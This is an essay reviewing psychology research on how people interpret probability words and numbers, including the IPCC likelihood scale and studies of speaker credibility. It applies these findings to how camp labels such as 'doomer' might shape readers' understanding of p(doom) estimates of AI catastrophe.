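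The same could happen when a newspaper quotes several AI researchers who each say there is "a chance" of catastrophe. Readers may infer a higher probability than they would from any one of the quotes. That could be reasonable if the researchers reached their views independently, but less so if they all belong to the same close community.

Numbers, like probability words, direct attention to one outcome over another. Teigen and colleagues asked participants what an analyst who says a price rise is "30–40% likely" wants people to think about, and they mostly chose the possibility of a rise. So a p(doom) of 10% probably directs attention to doom, as "a small chance of doom" would. Somebody who believes 10% and wants to reassure people would do better to say that catastrophe is unlikely.

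The choice of phrase can also reveal what a speaker is comparing the probability with. In an earlier experiment that Teigen and colleagues describe, people more often called a 30% chance of rain "unlikely" if it had fallen from 50% than if it had risen from 10%. After a rise, "a small chance" was a better description. A listener might likewise expect a doomer to say "a small chance" where an accelerationist would say "unlikely", even if both put the probability of catastrophe at 5%. If so, the listener could infer something about the speaker's camp from the phrase alone, without a label.

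### Words, numbers and the speaker's credibility

People prefer to receive probabilities as numbers, so speakers who use numbers might seem more credible. Experiments by Jenkins, Harris and Lark in 2017 and 2018 appeared to confirm this, but they used only forecasts that turned out to be wrong. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, also tested forecasts that turned out to be right.

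Collins and Mandel ran two experiments, the first with 258 people and the second with 601, in which participants imagined asking a financial adviser about a company's shares. The adviser said that a substantial rise was "unlikely" or "likely", or gave a chance of about 20% or 70% (25% or 75% in the second experiment). Participants were told that they had followed the forecast by investing or staying out, and then what happened to the price. They rated how accurate the forecast was, how much credit or blame the adviser deserved and how much they would trust the adviser in future. Collins and Mandel combined these ratings into a single credibility score and found the same pattern in both experiments.

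| Forecast of a rise | What the price did | Which format was more credible |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Rose, so the forecast looked wrong | Number |
| Low | Fell, so the forecast looked right | Word |
| High | Rose or fell | No difference |

Directionality explains this pattern well. "Unlikely" sounds like advice not to buy, so an adviser who says it gets more blame if the price rises, and more credit if it falls, than one who says "about a 20% chance." The number is more ambiguous and might even sound encouraging to somebody who thinks big gains are rare. "Likely" and "70%" both suggest buying, so the choice between word and number makes little difference.

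In the second experiment, Collins and Mandel also measured how far each forecast was from the outcome. This distance no longer predicted credibility once they controlled for how clearly participants thought the adviser had made a recommendation and whether that recommendation turned out well. Participants were judging the adviser mostly on advice the adviser had never explicitly given.

It is hard to apply this to p(doom), because nobody knows the outcome yet. Jenkins and colleagues found no significant difference in credibility between words and numbers before participants learned what happened, so a bare number may give an AI forecaster no advantage today. And if AI does kill everyone, nobody will be left to rate the forecasters. The case that matters is a low forecast of an event that then doesn't happen, and in that case words did better. If the result carries over, someone who said in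 2026 that catastrophe by 2030 was "unlikely" will get more credit for an uneventful 2030 than someone who said "20%", even if both meant the same thing. (The forecasts in the experiment were about making money, though, and people may judge warnings by a different standard.)

A camp label could supply the advice that a number alone lacks. Many listeners would probably take a doomer's "20%" as a call to slow AI down, and would be less likely to hear that in an accelerationist's "20%". They could then rate the two speakers differently for the same forecast. Collins and Mandel's results can't confirm this, because the adviser in their study had no known opinion about the shares apart from the forecast.

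(The participants in the second experiment took "unlikely" to mean 48% on average. Those of Wintle and colleagues had put it at 29% when they read it in a sentence and 22% when they read it alone. A typical reading from one group of people may therefore be a poor guide to another.)

### Severe outcomes and tact

People tend to take the same probability word to mean a higher probability when the outcome is worse, which is called the severity effect. *Tactful or Doubtful?* (Bonnefon and Villejoubert, 2006) proposes that this happens because listeners allow for politeness, rather than because frightening outcomes make them think of higher probabilities. For example, "Your bad breath is possibly the reason people shun you" doesn't express much doubt. A listener who thinks that a doctor says "possibly" to soften bad news will conclude that the real probability is high.

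To test this, Bonnefon and Villejoubert asked people in France to imagine their family doctor saying that they would "possibly" suffer from insomnia soon, and "possibly" from deafness. The two conditions were about equally common in France, so participants had no statistical reason to read the word differently. Participants rated how well each probability from 10% to 100% matched what the doctor thought, and said whether the doctor was unsure or was being tactful. The researchers excluded 131 people who thought insomnia was worse news than deafness and 16 who didn't answer that question, which left 810.

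| | Insomnia | Deafness |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who thought the doctor was being tactful | 17% | 60% |
| Average best-fitting probability, everyone | 59% | 67% |
| Among those who thought the doctor was unsure | 57% | 55% |
| Among those who thought the doctor was being tactful | 71% | 74% |

The middle row shows the severity effect, a difference of 8 percentage points. But the difference almost disappears among people who gave the same explanation for the doctor's choice of word. If only 17% of participants had thought the doctor was being tactful about deafness, the average for deafness would have been about 58%, slightly below the figure for insomnia. Among the 295 people who thought the doctor was unsure about both conditions, the averages were 57% for insomnia and 56% for deafness.

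This is good but not conclusive evidence for the politeness account, because participants were not randomly assigned to believe that the doctor was being tactful. Some may have first decided that the doctor thought deafness was probable and then picked tact as the explanation. Listeners do have some reason to allow for tact, however. *A direct and comprehensive test of two postulates of politeness theory applied to uncertainty communication* examined speakers and found that they changed the probability they stated more often, and by more, when they wanted to soften bad news or avoid blame than when they only wanted to inform.

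No outcome is more severe than human extinction, so the politeness account suggests that some readers who are told there is "a small chance" of AI causing it will take "small" as tact and assume a higher probability. But Bonnefon and Villejoubert tested only the word "possibly", which doesn't indicate how large a probability is. "A small chance" is harder to read as 70%. The setting is also different, since a researcher talking to a newspaper isn't breaking bad news to a particular patient.

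How common an outcome is also affects how people read a probability word, and for extinction this probably works against the effect of severity. People generally take a word such as "probably" to mean a higher probability when the event is common. Smits and Hoorens (2005), in *How probable is probably?*, cite a 1990 study by Weber and Hilton in which a chance word could mean a higher probability for mild health problems than for severe ones, and suggest that this is because mild problems are more common. Bonnefon and Villejoubert removed this influence by choosing two equally common conditions. AI has never caused human extinction, so a reader who thinks about past cases would take "a small chance" to mean a tiny probability. No experiment seems to have tested whether severity or rarity has the stronger influence when an outcome is both the worst possible and unprecedented.

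A label could affect this by changing how tactful readers expect the speaker to be. They might suspect the head of an AI company of playing down the danger to avoid alarming customers or regulators, and so adjust "a small chance" upwards. Doomers have no such reputation, so readers might take the same phrase from a doomer at face value. The politeness account therefore suggests that readers could infer a lower probability from a doomer than from an executive. In the earlier rational speech act example, the doomer label raised the probability that readers inferred, because they already suspected that the speaker believed 80%. Asking readers why the speaker chose the phrase, as Bonnefon and Villejoubert asked about the doctor, would help to tell these two kinds of reasoning apart.

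### Reading a phrase the way one would like it to be

If people interpret ambiguous statements in the direction they prefer, they should take "you are likely to have a heart attack" to mean a lower probability than "he or she is likely to have a heart attack". Smits and Hoorens tested this with Belgian students. Each student read the same statements twice, once about themselves and once about a randomly chosen student of the same age and gender, and translated the probability words into percentages. In the first study, 328 students read about various good and bad events. In the second, 108 students read only about health problems.

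Students in the first study read the words more favorably when the statements were about themselves, but the difference averaged only 1.4 percentage points. It was largest for statements that a bad event was likely, which students read as 6.5 points lower for themselves than for somebody else. There was no difference for statements that a bad event was unlikely. In the second study, the differences were 4.9 points for high-probability words and 1.9 points for low-probability words. One result did not fit simple wishful thinking, because students read statements that a good event was likely as meaning a slightly lower probability for themselves.

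Most p(doom) statements below 50% resemble the kind that produced little or no effect, because they give a low probability to a very bad event. "AI will probably cause our extinction" might lead to more motivated reading than "there is a small chance that it will". The comparison is loose, because extinction would happen to everyone, so nobody could think it will happen only to others.

The difference might come from ordinary use of context rather than motivation, since people can take "likely" to mean a lower probability when they think the event is rarer. The students also estimated how likely the events really were, and they thought bad events were less likely to happen to them than to others. Events with larger differences in these estimates also tended to have larger differences in how the students read the words (a correlation of 0.51). Smits and Hoorens favour motivated reasoning because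 threatening statements produced the larger effects, but the students' beliefs about their own lives may also be wishful, which makes the two explanations hard to separate.

*Motivated reasoning and verbal vs. numerical probability assessment* (Piercey, 2009) bears more directly on motives, because it used an accounting setting, where people often have reasons to reach a particular conclusion. Participants' assessments were more biased in words than in numbers, yet participants felt more justified in the verbal ones. Piercey's explanation is that somebody who calls a good outcome "somewhat possible" can later decide that the phrase meant something else. Participants were redefining their own words, so the experiment is better evidence about speakers than about listeners. It does suggest one advantage of stating a p(doom) as a number, since a person who said "20%" in 2026 can't reinterpret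 it later as easily as a person who said "a serious chance".

Readers' preferences can also affect how they interpret numerical ranges. A reader who is told "between 5% and 50%" still has to decide whether all the values in between are equally plausible. Two studies found that people's motivations and worldviews affected how they interpreted ambiguous ranges of this kind. The effect remained after the researchers controlled for numerical skill and general reasoning ability, but it shrank when they made the correct interpretation clear. Someone giving a p(doom) could do this by saying something like "between 5% and 50%, and most likely about 15%".

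Wintle and colleagues, however, found no relation between how liberal or conservative participants said they were and their best estimates of what the intelligence reports meant. That may be because the participants had no particular stake in the topics, and a general question about politics doesn't measure people's views on a specific issue. Readers' views on climate change do correlate with how they interpret the IPCC's probability words. Most people may have no stake in AI forecasts yet, but those who use labels like "doomer" usually do.

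The effects in these experiments were much smaller than the differences between readers. Participants read "possibly" as 8 points higher when it referred to deafness rather than insomnia, but the standard deviation across participants was more than 30 points. Whether the statement concerned the participant or somebody else mostly made even less difference. If camp labels had effects of about this size, they would matter less for how people interpret an estimate than whether it is given as a word or a number. But labels could have larger effects, because a listener may learn a good deal about what a speaker believes from the speaker's camp, whereas a patient learns nothing about what the doctor meant from wanting to stay healthy.

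### Numbers and what surrounds them

A number mostly makes clear what probability the speaker meant, but people can still react to it in different ways. Flugstad and Windschitl (2003), in *The Influence of Reasons on Interpretations of Probability Forecasts*, asked 126 American students to imagine needing surgery on a duct leading to their gall bladder. The doctor listed five factors that affected the chance of success and then said that, given all of them, the surgery had a 10% or a 20% chance of failing. For half of the students, four factors were favourable and one was unfavourable, and for the rest it was the reverse.

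The factors shouldn't have made any difference, because the doctor had already included them in the estimate. But students who read mostly favourable factors rated their optimism at 6.9 out of 9 on average, compared with 5.7 for those who read mostly unfavourable ones. Halving the chance of failure from 20% to 10% mattered less, raising average optimism from 6.1 to 6.6. Students who read about a 20% chance of failure and mostly favourable factors were slightly more optimistic than those who read about a 10% chance and mostly unfavourable factors, although that difference could have been random.

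A second experiment, with 240 students, ruled out the explanation that people hadn't noticed the number. The doctor now always gave a 15% chance of failure, and 98% of the students correctly recalled it afterwards, but the favourable factors still made them more optimistic. The factors had an effect even when students were told whether their chances were better or worse than those of most patients, so the students weren't just using the factors to work out how they compared with other people.

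In the third experiment, 241 students read that the surgery had a total 30% chance of being abandoned, because of either one possible complication or three. Those who read about three were less optimistic (4.2 out of 9) than those who read about one (4.8 to 5.0, depending on the complication), but their reported worry didn't differ significantly. Similarly, if one speaker explains a p(doom) of 30% by saying that humans could lose control of AI systems, and another adds engineered pandemics and war between great powers, the second speaker's 30% may well feel worse, even to a reader who knows that both figures are totals.

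Comparisons with other numbers have similar effects. Flugstad and Windschitl describe an experiment in which people read that 12% of women had a disease, and saw women as more vulnerable if the figure for men was 4% than if it was 20%. In another, people felt more disturbed by an above-average 30% chance of developing a health disorder than by a below-average 60% chance. A p(doom) of 20% could similarly seem moderate in an article that also quotes Yampolskiy's 99.99%, and alarming in one that instead quotes LeCun's much lower estimate.

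A camp label might work like one of these comparisons. If a reader thinks of doomers as people who put extinction above 80%, a doomer's 20% may seem reassuring, while 20% from an accelerationist may seem shocking. The reader could know that each speaker meant exactly 20%, adopt that as their own probability in both cases, and still worry more in one. An experimenter who measured only worry could easily mistake this for a difference in how the reader understood the number or whether they accepted it.

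The students in the surgery experiments also had little reason to distrust the doctor. If the forecast came from a doomer or an accelerationist instead, some readers would doubt the number, and a rating of optimism wouldn't show whether they doubted it or accepted it but felt differently about it. Flugstad and Windschitl checked that students remembered the forecast, but an experiment with camp labels would also have to ask readers what probability they believed.

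## The IPCC likelihood scale and its readers

The IPCC reviews climate research for governments. Its best-known finding, that humans are causing global warming, was "likely" in the 2001 report, "very likely" in 2007 and "extremely likely" in 2013. The press quotes this finding almost universally, according to Mother Jones' *It Is “Very Likely” That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014). Many people have therefore read these words without seeing the scale that defines them. Climate change, like AI, divides people into camps, so studies of the scale's readers show how people interpret probability words on a contested subject, though not how they respond to a speaker's label.

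### The scale

Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, define seven main terms:

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

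Authors may also use "extremely likely" (95–100%), "more likely than not" (above 50%) and "extremely unlikely" (0–5%). The boundaries are meant to be fuzzy, so nobody has to argue over whether an outcome's probability is 65% or 67%.

The ranges overlap, so an outcome with a probability of 97% is "likely", "very likely" and "extremely likely". But a reader may assume that authors choose the most informative word, as the pragmatic listener does in rational speech act models. This reader will reason that an author who meant 97% would have used a stronger word than "likely", and will take "likely" to mean roughly 66–90%. By the same reasoning, this reader will take "unlikely" to mean 10–33% rather than 0–33%. An author who follows the scale and calls a 1% risk "unlikely" will therefore mislead this reader.

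Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer that IPCC authors who have enough information give a numerical range, such as 90–95%, instead of a likelihood term. They also tell authors not to use "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge, which is how some readers of NATO's probability terms seem to have used 50%.

### Confidence is a separate scale

IPCC authors use a second scale, confidence, to describe how good the evidence is. They rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement about it as low, medium or high, then combine the two into a level of confidence from "very low" to "very high". Confidence is not a probability, so one can say with very high confidence that a well-studied coin has a 50% chance of landing heads.

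Mastrandrea and colleagues ask for high or very high confidence before IPCC authors assign a likelihood to an event. If evidence is limited and agreement is low, authors should say so. They should also report their certainty about a cause separately from their certainty about the effect that would follow from it.

A p(doom) estimate would be hard to justify under these standards. Experts disagree by several orders of magnitude, nobody has observed an AI catastrophe, and the event has no agreed definition. An author who followed the IPCC's rules would probably write "limited evidence, low agreement" and give no probability. That would be honest, but it would hide the difference between an estimate of 1% and one of 50%, which may matter a great deal to a government deciding what to do.

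*Confident, likely, or both*, an analysis of three special reports, describes criticism that IPCC authors applied the system inconsistently and that the distinctions between its two scales were unclear.

### What an IPCC likelihood expresses

The same likelihood term can stand for different kinds of probability. Mastrandrea and colleagues let IPCC authors base a likelihood on statistics, climate models or expert judgement. Some of the resulting figures are classical confidence levels. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated samples, which does not mean that this particular interval has a 95% probability of containing it. Other figures are Bayesian posterior probabilities, which express how strongly to believe a claim given the data and some starting assumptions.

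For example, the panel's fifth report calls it "likely" that greenhouse gases contributed between 0.5°C and 1.3°C of surface warming from 1951 to 2010. Readers can't tell from the word whether the calculation was frequentist or Bayesian. Since the panel uses both kinds, neither a purely frequentist nor a purely Bayesian definition fits all its likelihoods. They are better interpreted, more modestly, as scores for how well the evidence supports a claim under whatever method the panel used.

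A p(doom) is only a statement of somebody's belief, but readers used to scientific reports may assume that an AI researcher's "likely" is also based on a calculation.

### How the public reads the words

In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) gave 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report. For each sentence, participants gave their best estimate of the probability the IPCC intended, and the lowest and highest probabilities they thought the sentence allowed.

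One group saw only the words. Another could click a button at any time to open the official table. Two more groups saw a numerical range next to each word, a presentation called the dual format. One of these groups saw the official ranges, and the other saw narrower ranges within them.

| Word | Official range in 2007 | Median reading without range in the sentence | Median reading in dual format |
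|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

Without the numbers, people on average did not distinguish "unlikely" from "very unlikely". A quarter of participants took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Having the table one click away helped only slightly, and Wintle and colleagues found much the same with the American intelligence scale. Excluding "more likely than not", 13.5% of the ranges people gave fell entirely inside the official ones when they could open the table, compared with 6.1% when they could not.

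The dual format reduced the share of best estimates outside the official range from 53% to 41%, but many people still gave an estimate that contradicted a number printed in the sentence. Some of the sentences were confusing, such as one that called it "very unlikely" that heat waves "will not continue to become more frequent". Confusing wording probably doesn't explain the whole pattern, though, because Budescu and colleagues found no systematic differences among sentences that used the same word.

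Readers mostly erred towards the middle of the scale. Some of this is unavoidable, because anyone who misses the 0–10% range for "very unlikely" can only miss it upwards. A few large errors can also move an average a long way, so averages from this research need some care. If 80% of readers took "very unlikely" to mean 5% and the rest got it backwards and answered 95%, the average would be 23%, even though most readers had understood the phrase. Mother Jones reports means of 62% for "very likely" and 41% for "very unlikely", both nearer the middle than the medians from Illinois. But a confused minority can't explain a median of 33% for "very unlikely", because about half the participants must have given that figure or a higher one.

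The same three researchers then tested a nationally representative sample of Americans in a study published in 2012. Readings again fell too close to the middle, but this time they also varied with participants' political ideology and beliefs about climate change. In Illinois, the researchers had found no consistent pattern of this kind. People more concerned about the environment had tended to give higher readings of "very likely", but not of the other words. The pattern may have become visible in the national sample because it contained a wider spread of opinion than a university town.

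The dual format also helped in the national sample, and the benefit did not depend on ideology or environmental views. An equal benefit can still leave the gap between political groups unchanged. For example, if 50% of liberals and 40% of conservatives read a word correctly, and adding the range raised both figures by 10 points, the groups would still be 10 points apart.

*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes the design of a third study, published in 2014, which covered 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages. Almost 11,000 people read eight IPCC sentences, either with the official table or in the dual format. In every sample, people read the words as less extreme than the IPCC intended. The dual format brought their readings closer to the official ranges and helped them tell the words apart. It also made the words' meanings more similar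 across languages, which suggests that the problem isn't limited to English or to American politics.

### Changing the scale to suit its readers

The IPCC could also change its definitions to match how people already use the words. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, built scales this way and found that people understood them better than the official ones in both fields. For the climate scale, they took the meanings that Americans in the 2014 study gave to the four phrases in daily use, and chose the boundaries that produced the most agreement. They checked those boundaries against the readings of Australian and British participants. According to Budescu, about 40% of readings fell in the right range under the new scale, compared with 26% under the IPCC's.

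Part of this gain comes from using wider ranges. The IPCC's ranges for "very likely" and "very unlikely" are much narrower than ordinary usage, so a scale that follows ordinary usage has to widen them. Wider ranges include more readers' interpretations but are less informative. This would be a particular problem for AI catastrophe, where much of the argument concerns low probabilities. If "very unlikely" covered everything up to 15%, for example, it would describe both a 0.01% and a 15% chance of extinction.

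Budescu also recommends using ranges that don't overlap and letting authors narrow a range when they know more. For example, "likely" might mean 60–85% by default, but authors could write "likely (65–75%)" if the evidence justified it. The Illinois experiment supports this suggestion, because participants who saw narrower ranges gave narrower ones themselves.

### IPCC authors disagree with their own scale

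Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, surveyed experts who were contributing to IPCC reports in 2018. The experts gave the range of probabilities they thought best represented "likely" and "very unlikely", each combined with high or medium confidence. They did this for the bare phrases and for sentences from IPCC reports.

| Phrase | Ranges that fell inside the official one |
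|---|---|
| Likely, high confidence | 50% |
| Likely, medium confidence | 18% |
| Very unlikely, high confidence | 42% |
| Very unlikely, medium confidence | 20% |

This is a strict test, since an expert who took "likely" to mean 60–90% would fail it. Even so, the experts' ranges for "very unlikely" averaged 16 percentage points wide, while the official range is only 10 points wide.

The experts widened their ranges and moved both ends towards 50% when confidence was medium. The official system doesn't call for this, because it treats confidence and likelihood as separate, but it is reasonable to suspect that a true probability is less extreme when the evidence for it is weak. The phrase "likely (medium confidence)" is also awkward to interpret under the official rules, because a likelihood is supposed to come with high confidence.

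The survey was voluntary, and many of the 346 experts who opened it skipped questions, so the percentages may not represent IPCC authors in general. They still suggest that publishing a scale isn't enough to make specialists understand its terms as defined. Among the physical scientists, 81% said they followed the guidance's advice on confidence always or very frequently, compared with 53% of the social scientists. If AI researchers adopted their own scale, Kause and colleagues' results give reason to expect similar differences between, for example, people who train models and people who study their effects on society.

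### "Unlikely" can sound like dissent

The studies by Budescu's group count a reading as correct if the reader gives the right number. In *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues (2025) show that readers can agree on the number and still draw different conclusions depending on the wording. They ran eight preregistered experiments with 4,150 people in total, comparing "unlikely" with phrases that draw attention to the chance that the event will happen, such as "there is a small possibility".

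In the first experiment, 301 people in the UK imagined a televised discussion among climate scientists. One scientist said either that it was unlikely that temperatures would rise by 3°C or that there was a small possibility they would. Participants then judged whether this scientist agreed with the others. When the scientist said "unlikely", 53% thought the scientist disagreed and 15% thought the scientist agreed. For "a small possibility", the figures were 22% and 34%. Yet participants gave the two phrases similar average probabilities, 19% and 15%.

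A second experiment, with 481 people, found nearly the same difference: 48% inferred disagreement from "unlikely" and 22% from "a small possibility". "Unlikely" again conveyed a slightly higher probability, so the difference can't be explained by people thinking the scientist was giving a lower estimate. One plausible reason is that people often say "unlikely" to contradict somebody. They also use it for extreme outcomes. When people completed a sentence about how far the sea was "unlikely" to rise, 60% chose a value that none of the climate models on the graph they saw had produced. Only 11% did so when the phrase was "a small possibility".

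In the fifth experiment, 802 people read one of four statements attributed to the IPCC about the world warming by 3°C. They estimated how many of 100 scientists would agree, and said whether the statement made them think of the warming happening or not happening.

| Statement about warming reaching 3°C | Scientists thought to agree, out of 100 | Readers who thought of it happening |
|---|---|---|
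| "Unlikely" | 42 | 34% |
| "A small probability" | 59 | 75% |
| "A 10–33% probability" | 62 | 79% |
| "Likely" not to reach it | 40 | 39% |

The numerical range had a similar effect to "a small probability", which supports the earlier finding that bare numbers tend to draw attention to the possibility that the event will happen. Restating the forecast as a high probability that the warming would not happen didn't help. The wording didn't significantly affect people's concern in this experiment, although in a later one "a small probability" led to more concern than "unlikely".

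The effect on perceived consensus remained when Juanchich and colleagues controlled for political conservatism, education and whether participants had heard of the IPCC (76% had not). In another experiment, which compared "unlikely" outcomes with their "likely" complements, the differences in perceived consensus and evidence remained after controlling for belief in climate change. The researchers assigned the wording at random, so politics was unlikely to explain the effect even without these controls. The controls also don't show whether the wording affects conservatives as much as everyone else, which would require comparing the effect between groups. Juanchich and colleagues did compare the effect by familiarity with the IPCC and found no difference.

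People's expectations did matter, however, because the wording made less difference when a forecast exceeded them. In the sixth experiment, with 873 people, "a small probability" raised perceived consensus for a forecast of 2.3°C of warming in the UK but not for one of 4.1°C. People generally expected more warming than the low-emissions estimates.

These results support the idea that listeners can infer a speaker's side from the phrase alone. An AI researcher who calls extinction "unlikely" may sound like an opponent of the doomers, even if the researcher puts the probability at 20% and wants strict regulation. But the effect could be weaker for AI, since extinction goes far beyond what most people expect.

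### The reader's politics and the speaker's label

These studies changed the wording or measured readers' beliefs, but none varied the speaker, which was always the IPCC or an unnamed climate scientist. Conservative and liberal Americans read "very likely" differently, which shows that readers' politics is related to how they interpret the phrase, but not that a label on the speaker changes their interpretation.

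At least three explanations would fit the American result. Conservatives may have thought the events were less probable and interpreted the word accordingly. They may have thought that the IPCC exaggerates and adjusted for it, which would be an effect of the source. Or they may have ignored the question about what the IPCC meant and given their own opinion, in which case the study measured whether they agreed with the sentence as well as how they understood it. Researchers could separate the effect of the source from the other two by attributing the same sentence to the IPCC for some readers and to a group that doubts climate change for others.

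For AI, the corresponding comparison would be between how worried and unworried readers interpret the same unlabelled estimate. If worried readers took "a serious chance of catastrophe" to mean 40% and unworried readers took it to mean 10%, at least one group would have misunderstood it, but no label would have caused the misunderstanding. If researchers showed all their readers the estimate with the phrase "a doomer says", they could find the same gap and mistake it for an effect of the label.

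### What carries over to AI risk

The most transferable finding is that pairing words with numbers helps readers, which held in a national sample, across 17 languages and regardless of readers' ideology. This dual format should also help with p(doom), since "a small chance (5–15%)" leaves readers less to infer from a group label than "a small chance" does, though readers who distrust the speaker may still reject the estimate.

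The tendency to read likelihood words as less extreme than intended should also apply to estimates of AI catastrophe. If an executive calls catastrophe "very unlikely" and a doomer calls it "very likely", readers who see no labels may think the two estimates are much closer than they are. A label could then help readers interpret the words more accurately, because someone who knows that the second speaker is a doomer may realise that the speaker means above 90%.

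But the IPCC's scale would fit the AI debate badly. "Unlikely" would correctly describe LeCun's estimate of less than 0.01%, Hinton's 10–20% and Amodei's 25%, though the differences between them could change a government's policy. The IPCC's milder wording can also affect what people do. Juanchich and colleagues cite a computer game in which players were less likely to evacuate when they heard that a landslide was "unlikely" than when they heard that it had "a small probability". A useful scale for catastrophes would need more terms for probabilities below 33%, or would have to use numbers alone.

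Specifying the probability also leaves the event undefined. People in Illinois gave "likely" a higher value in a sentence about "the most extreme hot nights, cold nights and cold days" than in one about a sea-level rise of 4 metres. Budescu and colleagues suggest that this could be because the first event is vaguer, although the two also differ in other ways. They recommend defining events as precisely as possible before attaching a probability. "Doom" is at least as vague as an extreme hot night, so someone who writes "doom is unlikely (10–20%)" still needs to define "doom".

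There is also no official likelihood scale for AI risk. The IPCC defines "likely" as 66–100%, so a researcher can score readers' interpretations against that range. To do the same for an AI researcher's "likely", an experimenter would first have to ask the speaker what number they meant.

The first International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence led by Yoshua Bengio and published in January 2025, summarises expert opinion on whether humans could lose control of AI. According to the report, some experts consider this implausible, some consider it likely, and some see a risk of modest likelihood that deserves attention because it would be so severe. The summary gives a fair idea of how much experts disagree, much as the IPCC's "low agreement" would. But it attaches no numbers to the words, so one reader could take "modest" to mean 1% and another 20%.

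## Experiments that change who is speaking

To find out what a label does, an experimenter has to keep a statement the same and change the speaker. Researchers have done this often, mostly with American politicians and parties. Most asked whether people believed or agreed with the speaker, and few asked what people thought the speaker meant.

### What Trump or Harris meant by "likely"

People who hear that something is "likely" often infer that it isn't certain, just as they take "some of the passengers survived" to mean that not all did. Linguists call this kind of inference a scalar implicature.

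Gotzner (2026), in *Does It Matter What Is Said and Who Said It?*, tested whether people draw these inferences less readily when they oppose the speaker. On 1 November 2024, four days before the US presidential election, about 120 Democrats and Republicans read short statements attributed to Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. The statements used the weaker adjective from each of 70 pairs, such as "likely" and "certain". Participants judged whether the speaker meant, for example, "likely but not certain".

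Voters said yes more often when the speaker was their own party's candidate, by an average of 14 percentage points across the adjectives (95% confidence interval 12 to 16). The interaction between speaker and voter group in the model was −0.45 on a log-odds scale, which makes the odds of a "yes" about two and a half times as high for a voter's own candidate. Neither candidate's words prompted significantly more inferences overall, so the result can't simply reflect how Trump or Harris talks.

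If this carries over to AI, readers who sympathise with doomers will tend to infer that a doomer who calls extinction "likely" isn't certain of it. Opponents will more often think the doomer may be certain, and so read the statement as more extreme. Similarly, when an accelerationist calls the risk "small", opponents may be more ready to take this to mean "negligible".

The effect on the probability readers infer could still be small. Suppose people take "likely" to mean 75% when they infer "not certain" and 85% when they don't. If 14 in 100 readers switch from one interpretation to the other, the average changes by only 1.4 percentage points. These two probabilities are invented, and Gotzner didn't ask participants for probabilities.

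It is also unclear whether opponents failed to draw the inference or understood what the politician implied but were unwilling to endorse it. In a 2018 experiment by Diana Mazzarella and colleagues, which Gotzner cites, people were as likely to understand "some people hated your speech" as implying "not all" as they were with a more flattering sentence, but they were less likely to accept the implication as true. Gotzner suspects that something similar happened with Trump and Harris, but the experiment involving them can't show which explanation is right.

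A comparison with an earlier study, published in 2018, gives some support to that suspicion. Its participants read the same sentences from people called John or Mary, and drew the inferences less often than participants in the newer study did for either politician. The gap was 34 percentage points for the newer participants' own candidate and 19 for the opposing one. If distrust simply prevented people from working out what a speaker implied, they should have drawn the inferences less often for an opposing politician than for a stranger. Gotzner suggests that people assume powerful speakers choose their words deliberately. But the two studies had different participants, so the gap could have other causes.

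People also know more about Trump and Harris than about the camp a label refers to. A Republican has probably heard Trump speak for hours, whereas somebody who sees the word "doomer" in a newspaper may have only a vague idea of what such people say. That could weaken the label's effect. It could also make the effect less accurate, because the reader would have little besides a stereotype to go on.

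### Who counts as an expert

In a well-known experiment published in 2011, Dan Kahan, Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman described a fictional scientist with elite credentials to 1,500 American adults and asked whether the scientist was an expert. The credentials were the same for everyone, but some participants were told that the scientist considered climate change an established risk, and others that the scientist thought the evidence was unsettled.

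When the scientist called climate change an established risk, people with individualistic values were over 70 percentage points less likely than people with egalitarian values to consider the scientist an expert. When the scientist called the evidence unsettled, egalitarians were over 50 points less likely than individualists to do so. The researchers found similar patterns for nuclear waste disposal and laws on carrying concealed guns.

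Nobody had told the participants which side the scientist was on, but they could infer it from the scientist's conclusion. In the same way, a newspaper reader could infer that a computer scientist who gives an estimate of 20% must be a doomer. Readers therefore may not treat an unlabelled speaker as neutral. An experiment that compares labelled and unlabelled speakers may find little difference because many readers have supplied the label themselves.

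The result doesn't show that the participants were unreasonable. On the Bayesian account, a surprising statement should lower trust in its source, and people go wrong only if they count that doubt twice. Kahan and colleagues' question about expertise couldn't show whether anyone did that.

Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024), in *Politicized Scientists*, varied the speaker's politics more directly. They showed invented profiles of academics to 1,700 Americans. Posts based on real tweets revealed each academic's political leanings. Participants rated each academic's credibility and their own willingness to read that academic's opinions.

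| Scientist's apparent politics | Credibility compared with a neutral scientist | Willingness to read the scientist's opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Strong Republican | −39% | −42% |
| Moderate Republican | −9% | −8% |
| Moderate Democrat | −7% | −4.5% |
| Strong Democrat | −11% | −10.7% |

A second sample of 2,000 people gave the same main results. Democrats rated neutral and Democratic scientists about equally, and Republican ones lower. Republicans generally preferred moderate Republicans, with somewhat less confidence in strong Republicans and even less in Democrats. So a scientist's credibility depended on the reader's own party, but strong views also reduced it somewhat among readers who shared them.

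Alabrese and colleagues also tested 135 journalists, who decide which experts the public hears from. The journalists rated Republican scientists 33% less credible than neutral ones and were 40% less likely to include them in a newsletter. The penalties for Democratic scientists were too small to distinguish from zero, probably because most of the journalists were liberal. Camp labels could similarly keep some AI researchers out of the news if editors avoid quoting people they regard as doomers.

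These ratings probably overstate the effect of a label alone. A strongly partisan post shows how somebody argues as well as which party they support, and some participants may have objected to the tone. Calling an academic "less credible" is also easier than discounting a particular claim. It would be useful to know whether participants who gave a scientist a low rating would also have moved less towards that scientist's probability estimate.

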